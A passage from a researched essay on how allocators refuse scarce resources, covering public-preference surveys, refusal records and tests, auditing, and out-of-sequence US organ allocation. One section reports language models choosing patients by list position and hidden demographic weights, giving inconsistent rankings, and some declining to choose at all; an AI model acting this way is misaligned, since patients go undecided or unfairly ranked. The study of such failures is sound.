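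Johnson and Zhang found another sign that a person's position matters. When they told parents about one way the tutoring algorithm was biased against disadvantaged pupils, most of those who had rated it as fairer opposed it. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children stood to lose. A survey that reports only an average can therefore show clear support for a rule even when the people most likely to be refused oppose it. Pollsters should report that group's answers separately, and survey real applicants before and after they learn their results.

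### What a hearing changes

Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people accept losing more readily when they have had a chance to make their case. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that a fair procedure made the most difference to people with bad results. People who lose have more reason to examine how the decision was made than people who get what they want, and they can see from a hearing that the people in charge took them seriously.

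A hearing can make a decision seem fairer even when it cannot change the outcome. In an experiment published by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990, students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only once it was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure the fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A council could thus calm refused carers with an online comment form that nobody reads. This would raise measured legitimacy without improving legitimacy in the normative sense. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun has called procedural fairness a double-edged sword for this reason.

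A council that offers hearings should publish how many of them changed a decision or a rule. It should also tell people beforehand that a hearing cannot create more places.

Data & Society recounts a 2007 public meeting in Dallas about a new national algorithm for allocating kidneys in the United States. A patient with polycystic kidney disease spoke after a series of doctors and researchers. The proposal relied heavily on the years of life each transplant would add, which tends to favour younger patients. The transplant network later dropped it, and the rule that took effect in 2014 made much less use of expected survival. One speech did not bring about that change alone, but people who spoke up during those years could still influence the rule.

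### Asking the public for the weights

An allocator can try to build a rule from people's answers instead of asking them to comment on a finished one. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the best set of swaps, using priority weights that a committee has usually chosen ad hoc.

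Freedman and colleagues first asked people which facts about a patient it was acceptable to consider. They then described patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and had people choose between two at a time. From these choices they estimated a weight w for each type of patient, using the model:

P(i chosen over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If one type has a weight of 1 and another 0.25, people can be expected to choose the first 80% of the time. The algorithm still arranges as many transplants as possible and uses the weights only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps.

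Even as a tie-breaker, the method exaggerates the public's preferences. Suppose 60% of respondents would give a kidney to patient A and 40% to patient B, giving weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Whenever the two compete for the same swap, A gets it, and the 40% have no effect. A weighted lottery would reflect the answers more faithfully, but the tutoring survey suggests that the same public might dislike it.

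The answers are also less reliable than the weights suggest. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes "substantial diversity and instability" in the kidney studies. In one of them, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Many people would also rather toss a coin than choose when a survey offers that option, so a survey that forces a choice records their doubts as preferences.

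Asking a language model instead of people would not solve the problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models weighed patients' characteristics very differently from people facing the same dilemmas, and rarely chose the coin toss when it was available.

The information people see first can also change their principles. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) had non-experts choose which homeless households should get more intensive housing help. Most people were consistent at any one time, favouring either the most vulnerable households or those who would benefit most. But about a third of the time, people who had first seen numerical predictions of the outcomes switched from prioritising vulnerability to prioritising outcomes. The person who designs the questionnaire may therefore partly determine the allocation rule.

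All these choices were hypothetical, and Sullivan (2016) designed an experiment to test whether that matters. Participants said how they would allocate a transplant among human patients, and also among cats that needed one. The choice among cats was real because the experimenter would pick one participant at random, and the cat that best matched that person's stated preferences would get $12,000 towards treatment. Nobody could gain by misstating their views, so researchers can compare answers with and without consequences.

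The public's answers are more useful for deciding which facts may count than for setting exact weights. If only 21% want a patient's contribution to society to count, a few people changing their answers will not make that a majority. But the difference between a weight of 0.24 and one of 0.29 could easily disappear if the same people answered again a week later, so a committee should set the weights and explain them.

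### Local justice and its cost

People expect different institutions to use different principles, such as a queue at the housing office, urgency in the emergency department and exam results at a university. The political theorist Jon Elster called this local justice, meaning the principles that particular institutions develop for particular goods. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) applies his work to software. Customary principles include waiting time, lotteries, and women and children first. Three others depend on a person's welfare before and after they get the resource, and predictions make the most difference to these.

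Suppose that one housing place is available and w is a family's percentage chance of having a stable home a year from now.

| Family | w without the place | w with the place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 95 | 25 |

Helping those in greatest need gives the place to family A, choosing whoever will be best off afterwards gives it to family C, and choosing the greatest gain gives it to family B. If there were 100 places and at least 100 families of each type, following the custom of helping the neediest would give 20 more families a stable home, while choosing by greatest gain would give 40 more families one.

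In a 2019 study of homelessness services in a large American city, Kube, Das and Fowler estimated that assigning the existing places by predicted outcome would substantially reduce the number of families who became homeless again, but would leave a significant share of households worse off than under the existing system. Transplant services face a similar choice, because they usually put sicker patients first even though operating earlier on healthier ones might produce better results overall. Models are used to estimate how much overall results suffer under existing practices, so a model with overconfident predictions will exaggerate that loss.

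The public may accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of equity. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* examines online advertising for food assistance in California. Reaching a proportionate number of Spanish speakers meant enrolling fewer people in total for the same money, but most people in a national survey still supported giving weight to that goal. This tradeoff is easier to accept as a survey respondent than as someone who did not enrol because of it.

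A familiar rule has the advantage that refused people knew it beforehand and could plan around it, but it isn't necessarily fair. Elster's customary principles also include power and influence, as when American universities favour the children of former students. Before keeping or replacing a customary rule, an allocator should estimate how many people the chosen rule would leave worse off and who they are.

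## Specifying how an allocator refuses

An allocator can adopt a rule that most people accept and then run software that doesn't follow it. The Australian government did this when its software kept cancelling unemployment payments automatically after the law changed. A good specification lists what must be true of every refusal, in terms that a tester can check before the software handles a real case.

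### The refusal record

A tester can repeat a refusal only if the allocator has saved enough information about it. For the carer who missed a respite place by four points, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason code | Outranked |
| Rule version | Respite points guide, version 3 |
| Data used | Needs assessment of 14 September; 44 hours of care a week; six months on the list |
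| Score and cutoff | 66 and 70 |
| Exception considered | Checked, none applies |
| Next decision date | 1 March 2027 |
| Review route | Phone or letter by 12 January |

The rule version lets a reviewer rerun the case under the rule that applied at the time. The exception field should never be blank, because a blank could mean either that no exception applied or that nobody checked.

Five reason codes cover most cases:

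| Code | Meaning | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | Fails a condition that applies whatever the supply | Meeting the condition |
| Outranked | Qualifies, but the units went to people ahead | A higher place in the order |
| Nothing left | Qualifies, but there was no unit to give to anyone | More supply |
| Data missing | The allocator needs a named item before it can decide | Supplying the item |
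| Referred | A member of staff has to decide | The staff decision |

The label in the carer's letter, "qualified, no places left", could mean either "outranked" or "nothing left". The record should show which applied, because correcting her score could help her only if she was outranked. "Data missing" and "referred" are not final answers, so each needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. An allocator that draws lots needs a sixth code, "not drawn".

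When a patient becomes too ill for surgery while waiting, the new code is "ineligible", but the record should keep the earlier "outranked" entries.

### Six properties and their tests

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The same inputs give the same result | Run each case twice under the same rule version, with the files in a different order |
| Greater need never lowers priority | Raise one measure of need by one step and change nothing else |
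| Irrelevant traits change nothing | Change a name or another listed trait and rerun |
| No priority violation | Look for anyone served who ranked below someone refused, with no recorded exception |
| The stated reason is the operative one | Remove the reason and check that the refusal becomes an offer |
| Every request gets an answer | Match the request numbers that went in with the results that came out |

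For a lottery, the first test has to reuse the stored random numbers.

The second property is s(n + 1, x) ≥ s(n, x), where s is the priority score, n is a measure of need and x is everything else on file. With a points formula, a tester can confirm it by checking that no measure of need has a negative weight. With a more complicated program, the tester has to try cases, and even 28 facts with three possible values each make about 23 trillion combinations. Testing a sample of realistic cases will find common faults, such as the implausible liver scores, but can't rule out others. Referral rules need the same test, because when a rise in need sends a case to staff, the delay can make someone lose a place.

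People must agree on a list of irrelevant traits before they can apply the third test. A home address is irrelevant under most rules, but Pittsburgh's ventilator policy took it into account.

Suppose five people apply for two supported-housing places and the program produces these results:

| Applicant | Score | Result | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 81 | Place | – |
| Ben | 74 | Place | – |
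| Cara | 70 | Refused | Data missing (proof of address) |
| Dev | 66 | Refused | Outranked |
| Ella | 52 | Refused | Outranked |

The program passes the test for priority violations. In all six pairings of a refused applicant with a successful one, the successful applicant has the higher score.

The program fails the test of stated reasons. When the tester moves Dev to the top of the order and reruns the round, he gets a place, so "outranked" was his real reason, and the same is true of Ella. But when the tester adds Cara's proof of address, Ada and Ben still take both places. Cara might have spent a week getting a document that would have made no difference. The program gave the missing document as her reason because it checks documents before it ranks anyone.

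Recording "outranked" instead would not fully fix this, because without the proof she would be refused even if she ranked first. Either reason was enough to refuse her, so her record needs both codes. The test should remove both together, which gives her a place. Her letter can explain that she was third in line for two places and will need the proof next time.

### Writing the law as code

These tests can't show whether the rule in the program matches the statute. One way to keep the two consistent is to translate each article of the law into executable code. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for this purpose. The text of each article sits beside its code, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. Statutes often state a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else, and the language lets programmers keep that structure instead of merging everything into one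 long formula.

The case study is French family benefits, which go to households according to their number of dependent children. Legislators have amended the conditions regularly for nearly a century. The calculation depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version takes about 1,500 lines, including the legal text, and the same code runs an online simulator. A comparison with OpenFisca, an existing program for French taxes and benefits, revealed a discrepancy. Comparing programs that different people wrote from the same law is a good test, because any disagreement means one of them is wrong or the law has two readings.

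This layout might have prevented the unlawful cancellations in Australia, since anyone changing "must" to "may" in the legal text would have seen the automatic cancellation code beside it. Programmers can easily code "must cancel" but not the discretion in "may cancel", because the law gives no formula for it. "Reasonable excuse" and New York's catch-all ventilator exclusion raise the same difficulty.

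When a rule contains a vague term, the program should stop and prompt an official for a finding, then store it with the official's name and reasons. If programmers replace the term with something they can measure, for example by accepting an excuse only if there is a medical certificate, they change the law, and someone whose bus broke down would lose a week's money. The program can ensure that an official records a finding, but it can't ensure that the finding is a good one.

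French family benefits also have no queue. An allocator with a limited supply would need code to order requests, break ties and handle leftover units, and a statute may not specify how to do any of these.

### Language models as allocators

A fixed rule can pass all six tests. Some researchers have tried replacing such a rule with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested a GPT-5 model on 30,618 pairs of invented patients competing for resources such as an early appointment at a specialist clinic. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, yet the model chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. With the effect of position averaged out, a patient with a high-status job had a 30.5% chance of being chosen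 over a similar patient in service work, and an Indigenous patient had an 80.7% chance of being chosen over a similar White patient. The model also disfavoured major donors to the hospital and friends of its leaders, whom human staff have sometimes favoured.

Some people would defend giving priority to disadvantaged groups, but here nobody had chosen the weights or published them. The experiment probably exaggerates the weights' effect. The model had to pick a patient and could not toss a coin or pass the case to a doctor, so even a slight tendency decided the result when two patients were otherwise equal.

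The model also failed the repeat test. Gandhi and Balas sent it the same prompt 30 times for each of seven scenarios, and about 195 of the 210 answers matched the most common answer for their scenario. A points score would have given the same answer every time. They accessed the model as "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that can point to a different model after an update, so the name alone would not identify the rule version in a refusal record.

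Ranking a long list creates more room for inconsistency. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used real questionnaires from homeless households in St. Louis. A model compared two households at a time, and a standard method combined its answers into a ranking. The rankings from two runs of the same model on the same households had a correlation between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Their correlation with the city's vulnerability scores was between −0.20 and 0.22. Each run covered only about 40% of possible pairs, chosen at random, so part of the difference between runs probably came from the sampling.

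A follow-up by largely the same team, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two kinds of consistency. Within a run, a model may choose Ben over Cara, Cara over Dev, and Dev over Ben. No ranking can fit all three answers. The coefficient of consistency counts such circles:

ζ = 1 − (number of circles) / (largest possible number)

With five people there can be at most five circles, so a single one gives ζ = 0.8. Between runs, the measure is Kendall's τ:

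τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two runs rank the five applicants identically except that Ben and Cara swap places, τ is (9 − 1) / 10, also 0.8.

Across three sets of homelessness records and one set of emergency department records, a Llama model always had the best ζ and a Qwen model always had the best τ. Qwen also had the worst ζ in three of the four sets. A council that tested only ζ would therefore choose a different model from one that tested only τ. A model could pass both tests and still rank people unfairly, because it can be biased in the same way every time. Both ranking studies used small models because the team kept confidential records on its own computers. Larger current models may well be more consistent.

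### Changes in wording

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models how strongly they would favour each of two patients. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B, with the same benefit if it worked. The researchers then added one sentence of social information and asked again. Although told to focus on clinical factors, all four models shifted towards Person B when the sentence described B as the main caregiver for someone or as coming from a lower-income background. Calling that background "disadvantaged" made GPT-5-mini switch to Person B almost every time. Information about the patients' sex had no meaningful effect. The shifts were smaller when the clinical difference was larger, and disappeared when it was very large.

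The effect of the new sentence also depended on whether the model's first answer was still in the conversation. The difference was significant in 16 of 32 comparisons, while chance alone would produce one or two such results. Repeating the case without new information caused no significant shift. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models treat an added fact as a hint that it should matter. If so, a clerk who fills in an irrelevant blank on a form could move someone down the list. Testers therefore need to test the system as staff will use it, including any earlier conversation the model has access to.

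In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), describing the situation as a disaster made four of six models switch from a patient with an ear complaint to one with a hand injury. Claude declined to choose in 39 of 200 runs, and Qwen in 30. Unless the surrounding software catches these replies, the patients get no decision and the allocator fails the sixth test.

### Agreement with people

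When two kidney patients differed only in age or drinking, the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* generally chose the same patient as most people did. Their choices differed from people's more often on patients' dependants and in cases that required a trade-off. Their answers also didn't reflect how divided people are. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from each model.

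People and models differ more when a patient is to blame for their poor health. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compares how they allocate one kidney between a patient who had damaged their own health, for instance by heavy drinking, and another who had not. Among people, 67.6% chose the second patient. Models set to reason before answering did so 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, and in most of the remaining cases the models chose at random. The models held the first patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but rated it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis.

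This seems to contradict *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in which models rarely tossed a coin. The wording of the random option did not explain the difference. The likelier reason is that the two patients in the newer study differed only in behaviour that the models disregarded. The pattern did not always hold for other treatments. One Claude model chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but picked the patient who had never smoked in 85% of the hip replacement trials.

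People disagree about whether blame should affect who gets a kidney, so agreement with the majority is a poor test of an allocator. Its designers should decide whether blame counts, write that into the rule, and test whether the allocator follows it.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model's choices about dividing goods differed significantly from those of human participants, mainly on equitability, which means giving people shares that they value equally. But the models, like the people, would discard an item of little value rather than give it to one person and make another envious.

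### A transplant committee made of models

In a Toronto study published in April 2026, researchers gave language models the narrower job of simulating the committee that decides who may join the liver waiting list. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, a summary from the hospital network that ran the study, describes several models, called agents, each taking the role of one member, such as the surgeon, the cardiologist or the social worker. The researchers tested them on records of about 8,400 candidates from 2004 to 2023. The agents correctly identified 98% of the patients who should not have a transplant. Their predictions of whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit were 92% accurate at six months and 95% accurate at one year.

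Those figures are less impressive than they look. The patients who should have been turned down included simulated ones whose conditions automatically rule out a transplant, which a checklist could catch. A human committee had already approved the real recipients, and most people survive the first year after a transplant, so a program that approved all of them would also have been right most of the time. The hard cases are patients whom human committees refused, because nobody knows how they would have done with a new liver.

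Most of the agents' errors involved cancer or complicated medical histories. The team is now evaluating the system at several centres in different countries. The system determines only which patients are "ineligible", not which are "outranked", in the terms of the refusal record. It would be useful to know whether the agents reach the same verdict when given the same case twice, and whether changing the patient's job changes the verdict.

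### What AI developers say about refusals

AI developers publish documents about how their models should behave, including when they decline a request. Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". Claude also should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always match the text.

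OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2025 version, models should follow instructions except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). A safe completion helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest.

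These passages are mainly about harmful requests, and only part of Anthropic's rule suits an allocator. People should always be told that they were refused, and the ban on disguised poor answers would also rule out giving a patient twelve minutes while implying that it was a full appointment. The rule also lets a model withhold its reasons, which makes sense when the reasons might help someone do harm. But a carer who was refused a respite place needs to know why, so a council that builds its allocator on such a model has to require reasons in its own specification.

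### Deciding or only explaining

A council could instead let a fixed rule decide and use a language model only to turn the refusal record into a readable letter. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but its errors would be much easier to catch. Suppose the model writes in the carer's letter that she would have reached the cutoff with four more hours of care a week, when the correct figure is eight. The mistake doesn't change her place in the order. A simple program can also compare every number and reason in the letter with the record and block the letter if they differ.

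When the model itself decides, its explanation is more text from the same model, and there is no separate calculation to compare it with. To check whether the stated reason affected the decision, a tester has to remove it from the applicant's file and run the case again. One rerun proves little because the model's answers vary. If the model refuses an applicant 90% of the time with the reason on file and 80% of the time without it, the tester needs about 200 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably for that applicant alone.

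Language models are also an odd choice for applying simple rules. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the conditions for matching a kidney to a patient: similar height, similar weight and a compatible blood type. The models were right between 80% and 88% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a few lines of ordinary code would make no mistakes.

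A language model could do more good earlier, by reading letters and medical notes and filling in the form that the fixed rule uses. This is riskier than writing letters, because a model, like a clerk, can misread 54 hours as 44 and deprive someone of a place. The council should send each applicant the extracted facts, with time to correct mistakes, before it ranks anyone.

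## Auditing refusals

An audit checks how an allocator's decisions affected real people. Even an allocator that passed every test before launch can later refuse the wrong people because someone enters data late, Parliament changes the law or staff work around the ranking.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor starts with the refusal records, the rule in force on the day, and a working copy of the software from that date. The auditor can then replay a decision by running the stored data through the software and checking that the result is the same. When people compete for places, the auditor has to replay the whole round. If the result differs, someone has changed the data, the program or the outcome.

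Replaying a decision doesn't reveal errors in the recorded data or the software. The carer's original form shows 54 hours of care, but if the council reruns her case with the recorded 44, it will get 66 points again. Replaying Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations on the same software would have reproduced every one. The auditor therefore has to go back to the original documents for a sample of cases and apply the law without the program. This requires access to refused people's files and sometimes contact with the people.

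Staff also have to log events as they happen. American organ procurement organisations, the nonprofits that recover and distribute donated organs, have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so its timestamps are unreliable. When the national transplant network considered a faster way to allocate some kidneys, its data committee objected that nobody could tell how long a kidney had been on ice when it was first offered out of turn. According to OPTN's *Kidney committee meeting summary* (2025), the committee concluded that the policy "would not be auditable".

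### The outcome nobody sees

An auditor can check fairly reliably whether an allocator followed its rule. Checking whether the rule chose the right people is much harder, because nobody sees how a refused person would have done with the resource.

Suppose a hospital refuses 100 patients a place on a rehabilitation programme, and a year later 60 of them still can't walk unaided. The programme might have helped all 60 or none of them. Comparing them with the patients who got places doesn't show how many it would have helped, since the hospital may have chosen those patients because they were likely to recover. Later versions of a model also lack this information. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain group won't benefit, nobody in that group gets a place, so the new training data contain nothing to correct the mistake.

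An auditor can compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be similar in other ways. The auditor learns little from this about people far below the cutoff. A lottery gives a cleaner comparison because only chance separates winners from losers, which is another reason to draw lots when scores are too close to distinguish people. When neither comparison is possible, the auditor should report a range, such as 0 to 60 patients, instead of assuming an answer.

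### Skipped patients in the United States

American procurement organisations are supposed to offer each organ in the order of the match run, but in recent years they have often skipped patients.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, had waited nearly ten years when he came top of the list for an excellent kidney in 2024. The kidney had gone to a hospital in Illinois for a patient who needed several organs. When that operation did not go ahead, the procurement organisation, LifeGift, let the hospital give the kidney to any of its patients, and it chose a man 3,557 places below Marcus. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours, and a kidney on a pump can last up to 48. LifeGift's chief executive said it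 had acted in good faith to place the organ.

This is called allocation out of sequence, and the permission LifeGift gave the hospital is an open offer. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the allocation rules, identifies such cases by the bypass codes that staff enter for skipped patients:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 861 | Operational reason at the procurement organisation |
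| 862 | Medical urgency concerning the donor |
| 863 | No offer because of an attempt at expedited placement |
| 887 | Not offered, expedited placement |
| 799 | Other, with a written reason |

Expedited placement means trying to get an organ accepted quickly because it might otherwise go unused. Codes 863 and 887 therefore record that staff used expedited placement, but not why it was necessary for a particular organ.

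Skipping rose from about 1% of allocations in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports a steep rise for livers, from 5% to 18% over the same period. The starting figure depends on the counting method, since livers make up about a quarter of transplants and 5% of livers alone would exceed 1% of all organs.

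Henson and colleagues found that the share of livers for which procurement organisations skipped patients ranged from 2% to 39%, depending on the organisation. ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access* describes a separate analysis of livers from 2022 to 2024, in which 15 of 57 organisations accounted for half of all out-of-sequence allocations. A patient's chance of being passed over therefore depended partly on which organisation had recovered the organ.

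The match run worked properly throughout, but staff undid its ranking afterwards. An auditor who tested only the ranking program would have approved it. The bypass codes revealed what staff had done, since each one marks a patient who ranked higher but got no offer.

The codes are still an imperfect record. Current and former employees at 14 procurement organisations described practices that hid open offers, such as phoning doctors directly or logging an offer only if it succeeded. Some said they always entered "time constraints", even when that was false. A preprint, *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, argues that inconsistent coding also hides cases. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) analysed kidney data in which about 7% of skipped offers carried the code "other"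 and a written note such as "open offer". A count that left out "other" would have missed about a million skipped offers.

### Did skipping save organs?

Procurement organisations say they skip patients to keep organs from being wasted. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one in five donated organs in the United States goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. The government presses procurement organisations to place more organs, but hospitals, which it judges on how their patients do, turn many down, and each refusal uses up time.

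The national trend does not support the defence that skipping patients reduces waste. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity*, a law firm's summary of a medical study, reports that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 2% of the total in 2020 to 16% in 2023, while the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8%. But procurement organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, whose organs are harder to place, so waste might have risen even faster without skipping.

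Comparing organisations has a similar weakness. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often an organisation skipped patients and how many organs it got from its donors. But the OPTN plan to address skipping cites research in which the organisations that skipped most also handled lower-quality kidneys, so the harder cases could hide a benefit from skipping.

Yu and colleagues made a better comparison, between two kidneys from the same donor, which are usually of similar quality. They looked at 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 for whom one kidney was allocated in list order and the other out of sequence. The kidney offered in order was typically accepted at place 9 on the list, so these were mostly not donors whom every hospital was rejecting. For the other kidney, staff typically started skipping patients at place 393 in 2020 but at place 28 by 2024, although a kidney doesn't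 usually count as hard to place until offers have gone through about 100 patients.

The people who received the out-of-sequence kidneys were more advantaged. They were more likely to have private insurance or a degree, and 17% had their transplant before needing dialysis, compared with 10% of the other group. Among those who had been on dialysis, the typical time was 2.7 years, compared with 4.7 years in the other group. Survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

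However, two kidneys from one donor aren't quite identical. About 58% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. The study also covers only kidneys that somebody received, so it can't show how many would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list.

Official data have had the same gap. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, prepares a monthly audit for each procurement organisation, and its *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows one for an invented organisation. In the sample, three of the 710 organs allocated in sequence went unused, and none of the 156 allocated out of sequence is listed as unused. This is weak evidence for skipping because, as the report warns, the data leave out every organ that was never accepted, and the argument is about those organs.

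The evidence doesn't justify skipping on anything near the 2024 scale, but it does leave room for a fast route for kidneys that many hospitals have already declined. Joel Adler, a surgeon who worked on the paired study, says hardly anyone disputes the need for one (Yu, 2026, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*). The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* reports a 7% reduction in non-use in early results from a revised fast route that kept within the allocation rules. The network could test such a route properly by waiting until a set number of hospitals had declined a kidney, randomly assigning it to the fast or the ordinary route, and comparing how many kidneys in each group went unused.

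### Directives and a dashboard

On 21 February 2025 HRSA ordered the network to tighten its rules on offers, audit the use of "other", and show the public how often patients lose their turn. It also rejected the main legal defence for skipping patients, which relied on a federal rule. The rule lets a hospital that already has an organ give it to another suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go to waste. In a letter that June, HRSA (2025) repeated the government lawyers' view that the rule gives procurement organisations no authority to skip anyone.

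On 27 August 2025, the US health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence organ allocations (HHS, 2025). The dashboard put the rate for June at 15.2%, compared with 19% for all of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In April 2026, the organ transplant network's board heard that early data showed a fall since 2025 (OPTN, 2026).

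Some of that fall could come from changes in coding. HRSA had warned in June 2025 that staff might turn to kinds of skipping that the five codes don't capture. A more reliable check would require a valid refusal or a permitted reason for every patient ranked above the recipient. The network has been working towards this with a new definition of an offer, which would require staff to make each offer electronically, for a named patient, with a time stamp. In April 2026 the fast route for kidneys was still in development, and the board had paused some other parts of the work.

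For lungs, the network changed the ranking itself. In November 2025 its board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of distance in the lung score from 10% to 15%. The other weights shrank in proportion, so the points for being under 18 fell from 20 to about 19. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that skipping had risen after the previous score took effect, and that shorter journeys should make the list easier to follow. Public comments on the same page cite a letter from 17 patient groups, which objected that the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients on the list.

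If long journeys were causing the skipping, the change may help. But it also moves the rule closer to what staff were already doing, which lowers the count of violations without necessarily treating patients any better. An audit of the new score should therefore track deaths on the waiting list as well as the skipping rate.

### How many refusals to recheck

Auditors rarely have time to recheck every refusal, but a random sample can give a strong result. If a share p of refusals is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is:

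(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of refusals are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so if an auditor rechecks 300 refusals and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this limit, which is about 5% for 60 clean cases and about 0.1% for 3,000.

If the auditor finds three wrong refusals among the 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. These figures also depend on the recheck catching every error. If it catches half of them, finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the true rate is probably below 2%.

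A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 2% of refused people have a rare disease, 20% of their refusals are wrong, and all other refusals are correct. The overall error rate is then 0.4%. A random sample of 300 refusals would include about six people with the disease, and about 30% of such samples would contain no wrong refusals.

The auditor therefore needs a separate sample from that group. If 12 of 60 additional cases, all with the disease, were wrongly refused, the problem is obvious. When combining the samples, the auditor must weight each group by its real size. Adding them without weighting would give 12 errors in 360 cases, or 3.3%, when the true overall rate is 0.4%. If the group has only 40 members, the auditor should check them all.

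The same method works for reason codes. An auditor could take 300 organs that staff coded as short of time and check each code against the donor hospital's record of when surgeons removed the organ.

### Letting applicants check each other

Applicants can sometimes find errors that officials miss. In 2020 a pupil's tutor discovered that Boston had wrongly stopped many children from applying to its selective schools, which the city's own audit had missed. Grigoryan and Möller (2023) use this case in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* to motivate a measure of how easily participants can catch an allocator breaking its own rule.

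They assume that everyone knows the rule, their own data and their own result. A group detects a deviation if the rule could not have produced the group's results, whatever data everyone else had submitted. The auditability index is:

index = the largest value, over all possible deviations, of the size of the smallest group that detects it

A lower index is better. An index of 2 means that every possible deviation could be exposed by some two participants comparing notes. With N participants, the worst index is N, which means that some deviations stay hidden unless everyone compares notes.

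Two common ways of assigning school places fall at these extremes. Under Immediate Acceptance, which has an index of 2, a school fills its places with the highest-priority pupils among those who ranked it first, and those places are final. Under Deferred Acceptance, which has an index of N, places are provisional, and a pupil can lose one to a higher-priority pupil rejected by another school.

Suppose three schools have one place each. Ivy wants North and then East, Jon wants East and then West, and Kim wants West and then North. Ivy has higher priority than Jon at East, Jon has higher priority than Kim at West, and Kim has higher priority than Ivy at North. Under either method all three should get their first choice, but the office gives each of them their second.

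Under Immediate Acceptance, Jon only has to talk to Ivy to learn that his refusal was wrong, because he ranked East first and she got it after ranking it second. Under Deferred Acceptance, the same results could be legitimate. Kim might have ranked North first and been placed there ahead of Ivy, and Ivy might then have displaced Jon at East. Jon and Ivy can rule this out only if Kim tells them that she wanted West.

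Immediate Acceptance still isn't the better method overall, because Deferred Acceptance lets parents list schools in their true order without worrying about tactics. That is probably why many American cities switched to Deferred Acceptance. But a city that uses it has a greater need for an outside auditor. Chicago's school inspectorate checked more than 18,200 admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but one principal had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew.

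In a single queue for identical places, any two people can expose a priority violation between them by comparing their scores and results. A published cutoff can let one refused person detect a violation alone. Suppose the council gives a respite place to a councillor's friend with 60 points and refuses someone with 70. If it publishes 60 as the lowest score served, the carer who was refused with 66 can see that something is wrong. The council could hide the favour by leaving the friend out and publishing 71. Publishing all 112 scores and results without names would make this harder, because the council would also have to invent a score for the friend.

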